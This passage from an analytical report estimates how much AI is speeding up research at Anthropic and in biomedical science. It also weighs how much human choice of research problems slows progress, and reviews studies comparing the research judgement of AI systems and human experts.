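The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which ran the programmers' trial mentioned earlier, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

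METR's main measurement is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI to compare models across many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

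Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If METR learned how often experiments wait for someone to choose them, the public version doesn't include it.

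Anthropic's own estimates have been a little lower than METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

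The doubling concerns tasks with a clear right answer. Researchers trying to raise scores on these tasks already know what problem to solve and only need to decide how. This is close to having people set one goal for a whole field, the arrangement in which human problem-setting holds research back least. Lorica (2026) similarly says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence may not apply to messier work. A doubling on benchmarks doesn't show whether Anthropic is also finding new kinds of problems to work on twice as fast.

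### How much faster are the researchers themselves?

Of the three figures, the eightfold increase in lines of code merged by engineers is the most precise but the least closely related to research. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

With a few assumptions, the eightfold increase in code can still be used to estimate the increase in research output. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only the coding, that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and that research output is a Cobb–Douglas function of code and everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

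The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can replace thinking, reading and discussion. The table repeats the calculation for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, where higher values mean that code replaces these activities more easily.

| σ | Speedup of coding needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
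| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gains are so similar because researchers' use of time offsets the difference in how well code substitutes for thinking. If code is a poor substitute, researchers write it quickly and go back to thinking, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount.

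If σ = 0, every line of code requires a fixed amount of human thinking. A researcher could then at most double both, by doing no coding and thinking full time. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible. So either the extra code makes up for some of the missing human thought, or much of it contributes nothing.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, the ten programmers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. At a middle value of 1.83, eight times the lines is only 4.4 times the working code, and the gain in research output falls to a factor of 2.1. Researchers also build tools and tests that they would once have skipped, and many of these are barely useful. The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time matters even more than the verbosity. With every line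 counted in full, the gain would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of their time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The fourfold figure from the staff poll could be right, but the poll is weak evidence for it. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat less than fourfold. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed at which people finish tasks from the value of what they finish. Speed and value differ when people take on extra tasks because AI can do them quickly.

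It is also unclear what four times as much output means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several quantities called uplift. Redwood prefers to ask how much faster every employee would have to think, write, talk and do everything else, without AI, to be as useful to the company as they are with it. This is more demanding than asking how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. If all employees did everything four times faster, they would also choose experiments four times faster, so the measure includes human direction of research.

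Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the figure for Mythos Preview was about 1.55. It believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even researchers who really were four times faster would not make AI progress four times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. Redwood Research estimates the effect in two steps. Progress in algorithms grows as

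(labour speedup)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45,

which is a Cobb–Douglas function with slightly more weight on people. And about two thirds of all AI progress comes from better algorithms, while the other third comes from using more computing power to train the models.

If labour speeds up fourfold and compute stays the same, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times faster. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast as before. So most of the difference between fourfold output and twofold progress could exist even if human direction did not slow research at all. Doubling the overall rate of progress would take a labour speedup of about 5.3 times.

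By the same formula, the lines-of-code estimate of 2.8 corresponds to progress 1.5 times as fast. That agrees with Anthropic's judgement in spring 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Researchers can therefore be more than twice as productive while their company's models improve much less than twice as fast.

Redwood and Anthropic disagree about how large a labour speedup would be needed to double progress. Anthropic estimated in its report on Mythos Preview that doubling would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if it meant the fourfold figure. Redwood was very sceptical and thought that a 40-fold labour speedup would much more than double progress. Its formula gives a factor of more than five, although Redwood trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold. Redwood also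 mentions the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which doubling progress would require a speedup of around eightfold.

The exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, instead of 0.55, for a 40-fold increase in labour to at most double progress. That is below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Redwood considers plausible. Anthropic may have meant that a survey answer of 40 would correspond to a much smaller real speedup, and Redwood allows for this interpretation. But if Anthropic meant that labour matters so little, then human direction also matters little, because direction is part of labour and compute would be holding back nearly everything.

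METR's finding makes the low exponent harder to believe. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the doubling to estimate how much labour had sped up. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. If better algorithms alone doubled overall progress, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times faster. If labour and experiment compute also matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each further improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace requires an even larger speedup in labour. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is a tenfold speedup, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported.

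That is far from Redwood's 1.55 in the spring. Models improved in the meantime, but the size of the jump also shows how uncertain these estimates are. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who replied to Newman, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Did AI do it, or did more computing power?

The tenfold estimate assumes that growth in experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas, did not accelerate too. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the doubling. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this leaves out experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more of it.

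Suppose Anthropic increased its experiment compute by the same factor as its labour. The two exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to one, so algorithmic progress would rise by that factor too, and labour would account for 55% of the increase. Multiplying this by the 80% that METR attributed to AI means AI would account for 44% of the acceleration. Doubling overall progress would then require researchers to be only 2.5 times faster, provided they also had 2.5 times the compute, which is close to the 2.8 times that the code figures suggest.

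The correction depends on Anthropic having been able to expand its experiments that quickly. Extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips or be diverted from training and serving customers. If it became much more expensive as the company used more, Anthropic would have added less, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that progress doubled even though only labour accelerated and compute did not, and that this rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. Davidson still thinks compute could become a limit later. Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about how much compute Anthropic's researchers used for experiments in 2025 and 2026, which Anthropic knows.

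A change in the models may also have contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities had sped up across the industry, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. If reinforcement learning, the method used to train them, made progress easier for a while, some of the acceleration would have happened without help from AI researchers. METR also thought other causes had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

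### What would Anthropic gain by taking people out of direction?

These estimates allow a tentative answer for one company. Suppose direction took 5% of researchers' time before AI, the middle of Anthropic's single-digit range, and still takes as many hours per piece of work. If researchers are now four times faster, each piece takes 25% of the original time, including the 5% spent on direction. If AI took over direction and needed almost no time for it, each piece would take about 20% of the original time, and the speedup would rise from four to about five. Greenblatt's formula then converts the change in labour into a change in overall progress, with compute held constant.

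| Researchers' speedup now | Speedup if AI also set the direction | Gain in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 6% |
| 4 times | 5 times | 11% |
| 10 times | 20 times | 41% |

In the first two rows, human direction holds back AI research only slightly, and the loss is smaller than the uncertainty in almost every number used to calculate it. In the third row, based on Cotra's estimate, the loss is substantial because direction now makes up half of the researchers' work, up from a twentieth, even though it takes no more time than before.

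The last row is also the least reliable. At a tenfold speedup, everything people still do takes 10% of the original time. If direction took 9%, removing it would eliminate nearly all the remaining work, and the calculated rate of progress would more than triple. The calculation also ignores the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would reduce the gain over time, and the time experiments spend waiting for human decisions, which would increase it. It also assumes that AI would choose as well as people do.

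Human review could easily slow research more than human direction does at present. It accounts for some of the 20 points that remain after direction in the fourfold case, and Anthropic says it is where Amdahl's law has already shown up in the company. As with other checking, though, little of this slowdown comes from having humans set the problems. AI is also taking over some of the reviewing. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. IT之家 reports that the automated systems that monitor agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass only the 50 or so most serious to people.

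It isn't clear whether researchers are short of questions. Anthropic describes a surge of ideas and projects, far more than it can pursue. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher at the company who is "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Both could be true if the company has many ideas but too few good ones.

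The same summary quotes another staff member as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. As with testing all ten candidate diseases, nobody has to pick the best idea in advance, but the extra tests use up compute. Testing ten ideas when one well-chosen idea would have been enough takes ten times as many experiments, so a shortage of chips would make careful choice valuable again.

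The most useful missing data would show how researchers divide their hours between choosing what to do, explaining it to an agent, checking the results and everything else. A company could also record how long agents and chips sit idle waiting for a decision. Analysts could then replace the assumed 5% in the table with a measurement and add the delay that the 5% leaves out. Companies may not want competitors to see these records, but they could show them to outside auditors. Anthropic already plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

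## How much does human problem-setting slow laboratory and medical science?

Research at AI companies often waits for chips. Laboratories and hospitals also wait for cells to grow, committees to meet, patients to enrol and journals to reply, and most of this waiting would happen whether people or AI chose the question. In a typical biomedical project, having people choose the question would add about a tenth to the total time, even if AI did the reading, analysis and writing a hundred times faster. The increase would be much larger if experiments and approvals sped up too.

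### Where six years of biomedical research go

In 2025 Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers how long each of the nine research tasks had taken in a project each had led. The projects, which produced papers in leading journals including *Nature* and *Immunity*, took just over six years on average.

| Task | Average months | Share of project |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and synthesising the literature | 2.9 | 4% |
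| Ideas and hypotheses | 3.8 | 5% |
| Designing experiments | 4.6 | 6% |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 3% |
| Running experiments | 19.9 | 27% |
| Analysing data | 12.4 | 17% |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 | 8% |
| Writing the paper | 7.1 | 10% |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 19% |

The share for ideas and hypotheses ranged from 2.5% to 10% in individual projects. Since this task includes turning a problem into testable hypotheses, 5% is probably too high for people who only choose the problem. Still, 3.8 months is close to the three months that Alon asks of new students.

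These estimates are eight people's recollections of projects that succeeded. One of them wrote that they "expect to be wrong about most of" their estimates. The same researcher's project spent 12 months on experiments that optimised the wrong thing. That is three times the average time spent on ideas and hypotheses, so a few more weeks of choosing what to optimise would have been worthwhile if they had prevented the mistake.

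### Speedups that measure different things

Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed papers published up to March 2025 and estimated that AI at that time could make research about twice as fast. They thought future systems might speed up physical work 25-fold and cognitive work 100-fold. They based these estimates on 20 speedup figures from 16 publications. The figures range from 1.3-fold to 225-fold and are hard to compare.

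The 225-fold speedup is the midpoint of a range for BioResearcher, a system that completed a cycle of computer-only research in about eight hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people. That comparison includes people's nights and weekends. If they worked 40 hours a week, the system took 35 to 70 times fewer hours than they did. The 40-fold speedup for a chemistry robot comes partly from handling 16 samples at once, so it measures throughput. Some of the lower figures come from consulting and office writing, not science.

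Three of the 20 figures come from one protein-engineering project. It took six months instead of the usual six to twelve, a speedup of one to two times. Its researchers thought better planning could have cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. Hebenstreit and colleagues entered the result and both projections as separate data points.

Making one step of a project much faster can do little to speed up the whole project. A commercial cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that scientists order remotely, claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. But it reports that the average time to publication only halved, from nearly two years to one.

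Seven of the eight researchers thought a 100-fold speedup was too high for generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25-fold was too high for running experiments. The researchers found large speedups more plausible for writing papers and obtaining ethics approval.

### Where human direction ranks among the limits

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked the eight experts to rate twelve possible limits on the acceleration. Six rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as a major or crucial limit. The other two rated it as moderate, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that all the experts identified a critical bottleneck.

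Human ethical judgement came next, with five ratings of major or crucial. Biological time limits, the quality of input data, human accountability and the adaptation of institutions each received four. Human strategic direction, the item closest to problem-setting, received three, all of them major. The other five raters called it minor or insignificant.

This suggests that experienced researchers worry less about people choosing directions than about other kinds of human oversight. However, if one respondent had raised one answer, choosing directions would have tied with biological time limits. Most of the ethical oversight also doesn't result from human problem-setting, because a study that takes blood from 200 people needs approval even if an AI thought of it.

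### The Virtual Lab, from question to bench

In July 2025, researchers at Stanford and the non-profit research organisation Biohub described the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents, in *Nature*. James Zou and John Pak, who led the work, asked it to design proteins that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

An AI agent acting as principal investigator assembled a team of three other agents, an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, while another agent acted as a critic. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports that the agents chose to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, instead of full antibodies, reasoning that smaller molecules are easier to model reliably. They then chose the software and wrote code that repeatedly mutated four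 known nanobodies and scored the results.

The agents produced 92 designs in a few days. Core planning took one to two hours of discussion, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). Pak's laboratory then made and tested the proteins. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that bacteria produced more than 90% of them in soluble form. Two designs gained the ability to bind to a recent variant, and one of them also bound to a second variant. Before either design could become a treatment, researchers would still have to find out whether it neutralises the virus, how long it lasts in the body and whether it is safe.

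Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that people wrote about 1% of the words in the conversations. Zou separately estimated that the team intervened about 1% of the time. Neither figure measures the human share of the project's duration. If agents write 100 times faster than people, a person takes about as long to write 1% of the words as the agents take to write the other 99%. The figures also leave out the bench work and the time people spent reading transcripts and building the tools that agents requested.

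Short human instructions can also have a large effect on the results. Zou's group gave the agents their question and a budget constraint that ruled out ideas too expensive to test. Kim and colleagues note that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people write the agenda. Pak told The Stanford Daily that the agents didn't know what equipment the laboratory had or what interested its staff, so the bench scientists had to pick from the agents' suggestions. This selection is hypothesis review, and the project would have needed less of it if the agents had known more about the laboratory.

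### More ideas than anyone can test

Pak said that the Virtual Lab "gave us more work, in a sense", because it produced more ideas to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that this will happen across science. AI agents make hypotheses abundant and easy to produce, but testing them still takes physical work and depends on slow institutions. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time at experimental facilities, and more hypotheses will increase the competition for it.

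The essay cites the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis-generating system, within two days it ranked the team's unpublished explanation first among its hypotheses. Having the hypothesis at the start might have saved years. But the team would still have had to test it, and Penadés could tell the answer was right only because the team had already done the experiments.

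The argument draws on interviews with ten of Google DeepMind's own researchers and engineers, and some of the company's products and laboratories would benefit if governments followed its advice. It is still plausible, and Pak's experience supports it. Cory-Wright, writing from outside the company, argues similarly in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that laboratory experiments and clinical trials cannot grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas.

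Choosing the right hypotheses is more valuable when laboratory time is scarce. Suppose Pak's team could have tested only ten of the 92 nanobodies. A random selection of ten would have had a 21% chance of including at least one of the two successes. Someone who could reliably include one of them would have made success almost five times as likely. That skill would have made no difference if the team could test all 92.

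This is true whether a person or an AI makes the selection. In the Robin project, a language model ranked the candidates and people took the top ones. A reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggested testing two or three lower-ranked candidates along with the best ones each time. If the lower-ranked ones succeeded just as often, the ranking would add little.

When equipment is scarce, slow choices also cause less delay, because a team can choose its next experiment while it waits. But a bad choice wastes equipment time that another project could have used. In laboratory science, the quality of the choice therefore usually matters more than its speed.

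### What people do in automated laboratories

Automated (or "self-driving") laboratories use robots to run experiments and software to choose the next one. They are the most obvious way to reduce the physical share, and reports on a few recent projects describe in some detail the work people still did.

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an AI agent to a robotic chemistry platform and asked it to improve a reaction. Over 23 experiments, the yield rose from 30% to 59%. The project lasted 128 hours. The platform was busy for 34 of them and the agent for a little over two. Most of the 94 hours when the platform was idle were nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware.

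The operator sent the agent 69 messages or instructions. At five minutes each, these would have taken almost six hours, or 4.5% of the total. Only some of that time went to problem-setting. The operator once asked the agent to investigate a yield of exactly zero, which was help with execution. The operator also changed the objective partway through, and the agent kept the earlier results and continued. A technician had to certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry could begin. Letting AI choose the reaction would not have removed this check or the hardware stop.

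In a larger project, people set one goal, to make a protein more cheaply without living cells, and OpenAI's GPT-5 worked on it for six months. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the model designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. After six rounds and more than 29,000 different mixtures, the cost had fallen to $422 a gram, 40% below the best published result.

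Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours, so six rounds needed at least five days of incubation. The equipment could not run every plate at once, and over those six months Ginkgo's staff also reformulated chemicals that dispensed badly, bought others that GPT-5 had suggested, changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract. Some of the gain came from these changes, all of which count as execution.

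Research takes longer when people choose every experiment. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared a team of chemists with a language model in a search for better catalysts. Möller and colleagues report that the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each. The model needed about an hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. However, the chemists' catalyst was more active on average than those from the model's two runs.

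Setting problems requires far less human involvement than choosing every experiment. Even when people chose every experiment, they only halved the rate at which experiments were run, and in this case the result was better.

### How much would people add to a six-year project?

The survey's averages can go into the earlier formula for a project with a physical share. The eight researchers' averages were about 68 days for ethics approval and 414 days from journal submission to publication. Both are consistent with studies cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues, in which ethics approval took 50 to 138 days on average and publication took 91 to 639 days.

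Suppose people still spend the full 3.75 months on ideas and hypotheses, while AI makes reading, experiment design, analysis, interpretation and writing 100 times faster. In the autonomous baseline, AI also generates the ideas 100 times faster. In the first row of the table, experiments, approvals and publication stay at their old speed.

| What else speeds up | Months with people choosing | Months in the autonomous baseline | Slowdown |
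|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.8 | 36.1 | 1.10 |
| Approvals and publication, 100-fold | 24.1 | 20.4 | 1.18 |
| Experiments, in automated laboratories | 25.5 | 21.8 | 1.17 |
| All of these | 9.8 | 6.1 | 1.61 |
| All of these, with simulation replacing 90% of biological waiting | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.29 |

The rows with automated laboratories assume that three quarters of experimental time becomes 25 times faster and the rest cannot be shortened. Hebenstreit and colleagues use the same proportion in their example, where biological waiting takes up 3 of the 12 months of physical work. The 90% in the last row is only an illustration. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out simulation as a replacement for experiments because its effects are so hard to predict.

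Human choice of problems adds 3.7 months in every row, but it is the largest part of the project only in the last row, where several other changes have made research much faster. Speeding up the laboratory alone wouldn't make human choice the largest part, because approvals and publication would still take nearly 16 months.

If people spent only one month choosing the problem and left the hypotheses to AI, they would add 3% to the project's time in the first row and 61% in the last. They might add no time if they chose the next problem while journals reviewed the previous paper, but not if publication took only a few days.

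Human choice slows clinical research proportionally less. Recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years, according to Blekhman. Adding a two-year trial to the first row would reduce the slowdown from 10% to 6%. One of the eight researchers had to wait three months after a treatment to measure its effect, and AI can't shorten such a wait unless another measurement can reliably replace that one.

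Some laboratory work has already become much faster. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, in which equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours. The team found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks, instead of an estimated 60 by conventional methods. Two weeks spent choosing the question would add about 3% to a 60-week search but 40% to a five-week one. The scientists still stayed involved in the faster search. They could inspect and edit the model that guided it, and the paper describes their expertise as the main innovation.

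### Waiting for committees and funders

Peer review is slow mostly because papers spend so long waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, review took 17 weeks, though other evidence suggests that reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Institutions could therefore save a lot of time by shortening the wait, even if reviewers worked no faster.

Scientists can also get some approvals in advance. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal-testing facility, got its protocols approved beforehand and kept veterinarians on standby. People still approve the work, but the company can test a new design without waiting for them if the design fits an existing protocol.

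Grant review is partly problem-setting, because a funding committee decides which questions researchers can afford to pursue. Blekhman puts the time from submission to award at 12 to 18 months. AI could lengthen this wait. Google DeepMind warns that scientists are using AI to write more applications, and that good writing has become a weaker sign of a proposal's quality.

The eight researchers' timelines have no separate entry for grants. If each project also waited 15 months for a grant, human choice would make the project in the first row of the table 52% longer, instead of 10%. With approvals, publication and laboratories all accelerated, the project would take about four times as long as in the autonomous baseline. These figures assume that AI-chosen questions would not need a grant decision. If a committee reviewed those too, the wait would be the same whether humans or AI chose the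 question.

Funders could also shorten the wait while people still choose the problems. Blekhman suggests funding proposals within four weeks of submission. At that speed, the slowdown would fall from fourfold to about 1.8-fold. Funders could remove most of the remaining wait by supporting a laboratory for several years and letting its scientists choose their own projects.

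## Do humans choose research questions better than AI does?

The delay calculations so far assume that people and AI choose equally good questions. If people choose better ones, the benefit could more than make up for the delay, but if they choose worse ones, the wasted work would add to it.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten-week projects one after another. If AI chooses the questions instantly and 20% of the projects succeed, the laboratory gets 1.04 successes a year. If people choose the questions and spend two weeks on each choice, each project takes twelve weeks. The laboratory then gets 1.3 successes a year if 30% of the projects succeed, which is 25% more than with AI. If only 15% succeed, it gets 0.65, which is 38% fewer than with AI. The laboratory gets the same number of successes either way if 24% of the projects people choose succeed.

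The success rate they need rises quickly as projects get shorter:

| Work on each project after the choice | Total time with people choosing | Success rate people need to match AI's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 52 weeks | 20.8% |
| 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 24% |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 40% |
| 2 days | 16 days | 160% |

In fields where projects take a long time, humans need only slightly better judgement than AI to keep up with it. When projects take two days, humans would fall behind even if every project they chose succeeded, unless the answers to their questions were also worth at least 1.6 times as much as the answers to AI's.

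Researchers call this kind of judgement *research taste*, and since 2025 they have tried to measure it in AI systems. A post introducing one such attempt, *TastyBench*, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Problem-setting mostly requires strategic taste, but nearly all the measurements are of tactical taste, because it is much easier to tell whether an approach worked than whether the problem was worth solving.

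### The first tests, in 2025

Early studies found that reviewers liked AI's research ideas more than experts' ideas when they judged the ideas before anyone had carried them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether this advantage remained after the research was done. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language processing. An AI agent had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

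Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI ones had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. This final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the AI ideas' scores had clearly fallen further. The initial scores also predicted the later ones poorly. The AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, but the results are still a good reason to be wary of any study that rates proposals nobody has carried out.

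People don't seem to be good at predicting which research ideas will succeed either. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed experts pairs of published ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. Even the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, averaged only 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search the literature was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4%).

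That is a difference of only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement, much less than they would before committing months of work. But the trained system also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, whereas models without the special training did no better than chance. A year later, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reported 77.1% on a similar test for a much smaller model, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training, but included no human comparison. Together these results suggest that a model can learn to predict which method will win from the record of past winners, and that general ability alone gives it little of this skill.

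### When the problem is fixed

The best recent evidence that AI can match experts comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each person or model had 40 hours on one processor.

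Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how little computing a researcher needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost $282 instead of $9,123. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this pace continues, any comparison between people and AI will be out of date within a year.

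But part of the result reflects speed. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less computing, while the quality of models' final results, ignoring the computing they used, has been doubling only every 14.6 months. Fable 5.1, another leading model, also rarely repeated a run, whereas the strongest human researchers measured how much a result varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. An AI reviewer found no component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions from the models, though it found none in the experts' submissions either.

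Anthropic tested smaller decisions made during real work. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. It picked the suggestion of the company's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

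The company chose these moments because the human had gone wrong, so the 64% is better evidence of progress between models than of who has better judgement. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the April model also scored 20% there, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds of all moments were detours, which seems unlikely for competent researchers. A model that is often right when its user is wrong could still provide a valuable second opinion, if the user could tell which suggestions to follow.

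Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind, he picked two candidates using decades of expertise and a literature review, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

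This is encouraging for AI, but Peltz had already chosen the disease, and five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five would have worked whoever picked them, and chance decided who did, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The account also comes from the company that makes Co-Scientist, which presumably had less reason to publicise a case where the expert won.

### What AI studies when it can choose

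A few studies give AI more say in choosing research questions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five follow-up experiments that needed few resources and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI agents then ran every experiment, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

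Of 415 proposals, the auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, and 5% opened a new direction. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have. However, Kanke found no evidence that the rankings did better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first. If that is right, current models may be better at producing worthwhile questions than at choosing among them. But no human researchers took part, and they might not have ranked the experiments any better.

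The models also tended to make similar choices. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or as a team. A thousand copies of a model could easily waste much of their effort repeating one another's work. A thousand human laboratories are less likely to do so because they have different histories, equipment and interests.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found the same narrowness on a larger scale. They gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. In one area, they labelled each paper or proposal by the task it addressed. The human papers covered 200 tasks. An equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered only 36 when the agents could choose freely. The proposals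 covered 125 tasks when the researchers assigned topics in proportion to their frequency in the existing literature, and 192 when agents could also read one another's work. So most of the variety came from topics that people had already chosen.

Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most of them weren't overlooked opportunities.

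The comparison probably favours people. Researchers often abandon projects that fail, so published papers have already passed a test that the proposals haven't. The reviewers also guessed correctly that most of the proposals came from AI. None of the six models was among the strongest available. Proposals from the best-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 47 overall, almost level with the human papers, and scored higher than them on soundness and contribution.

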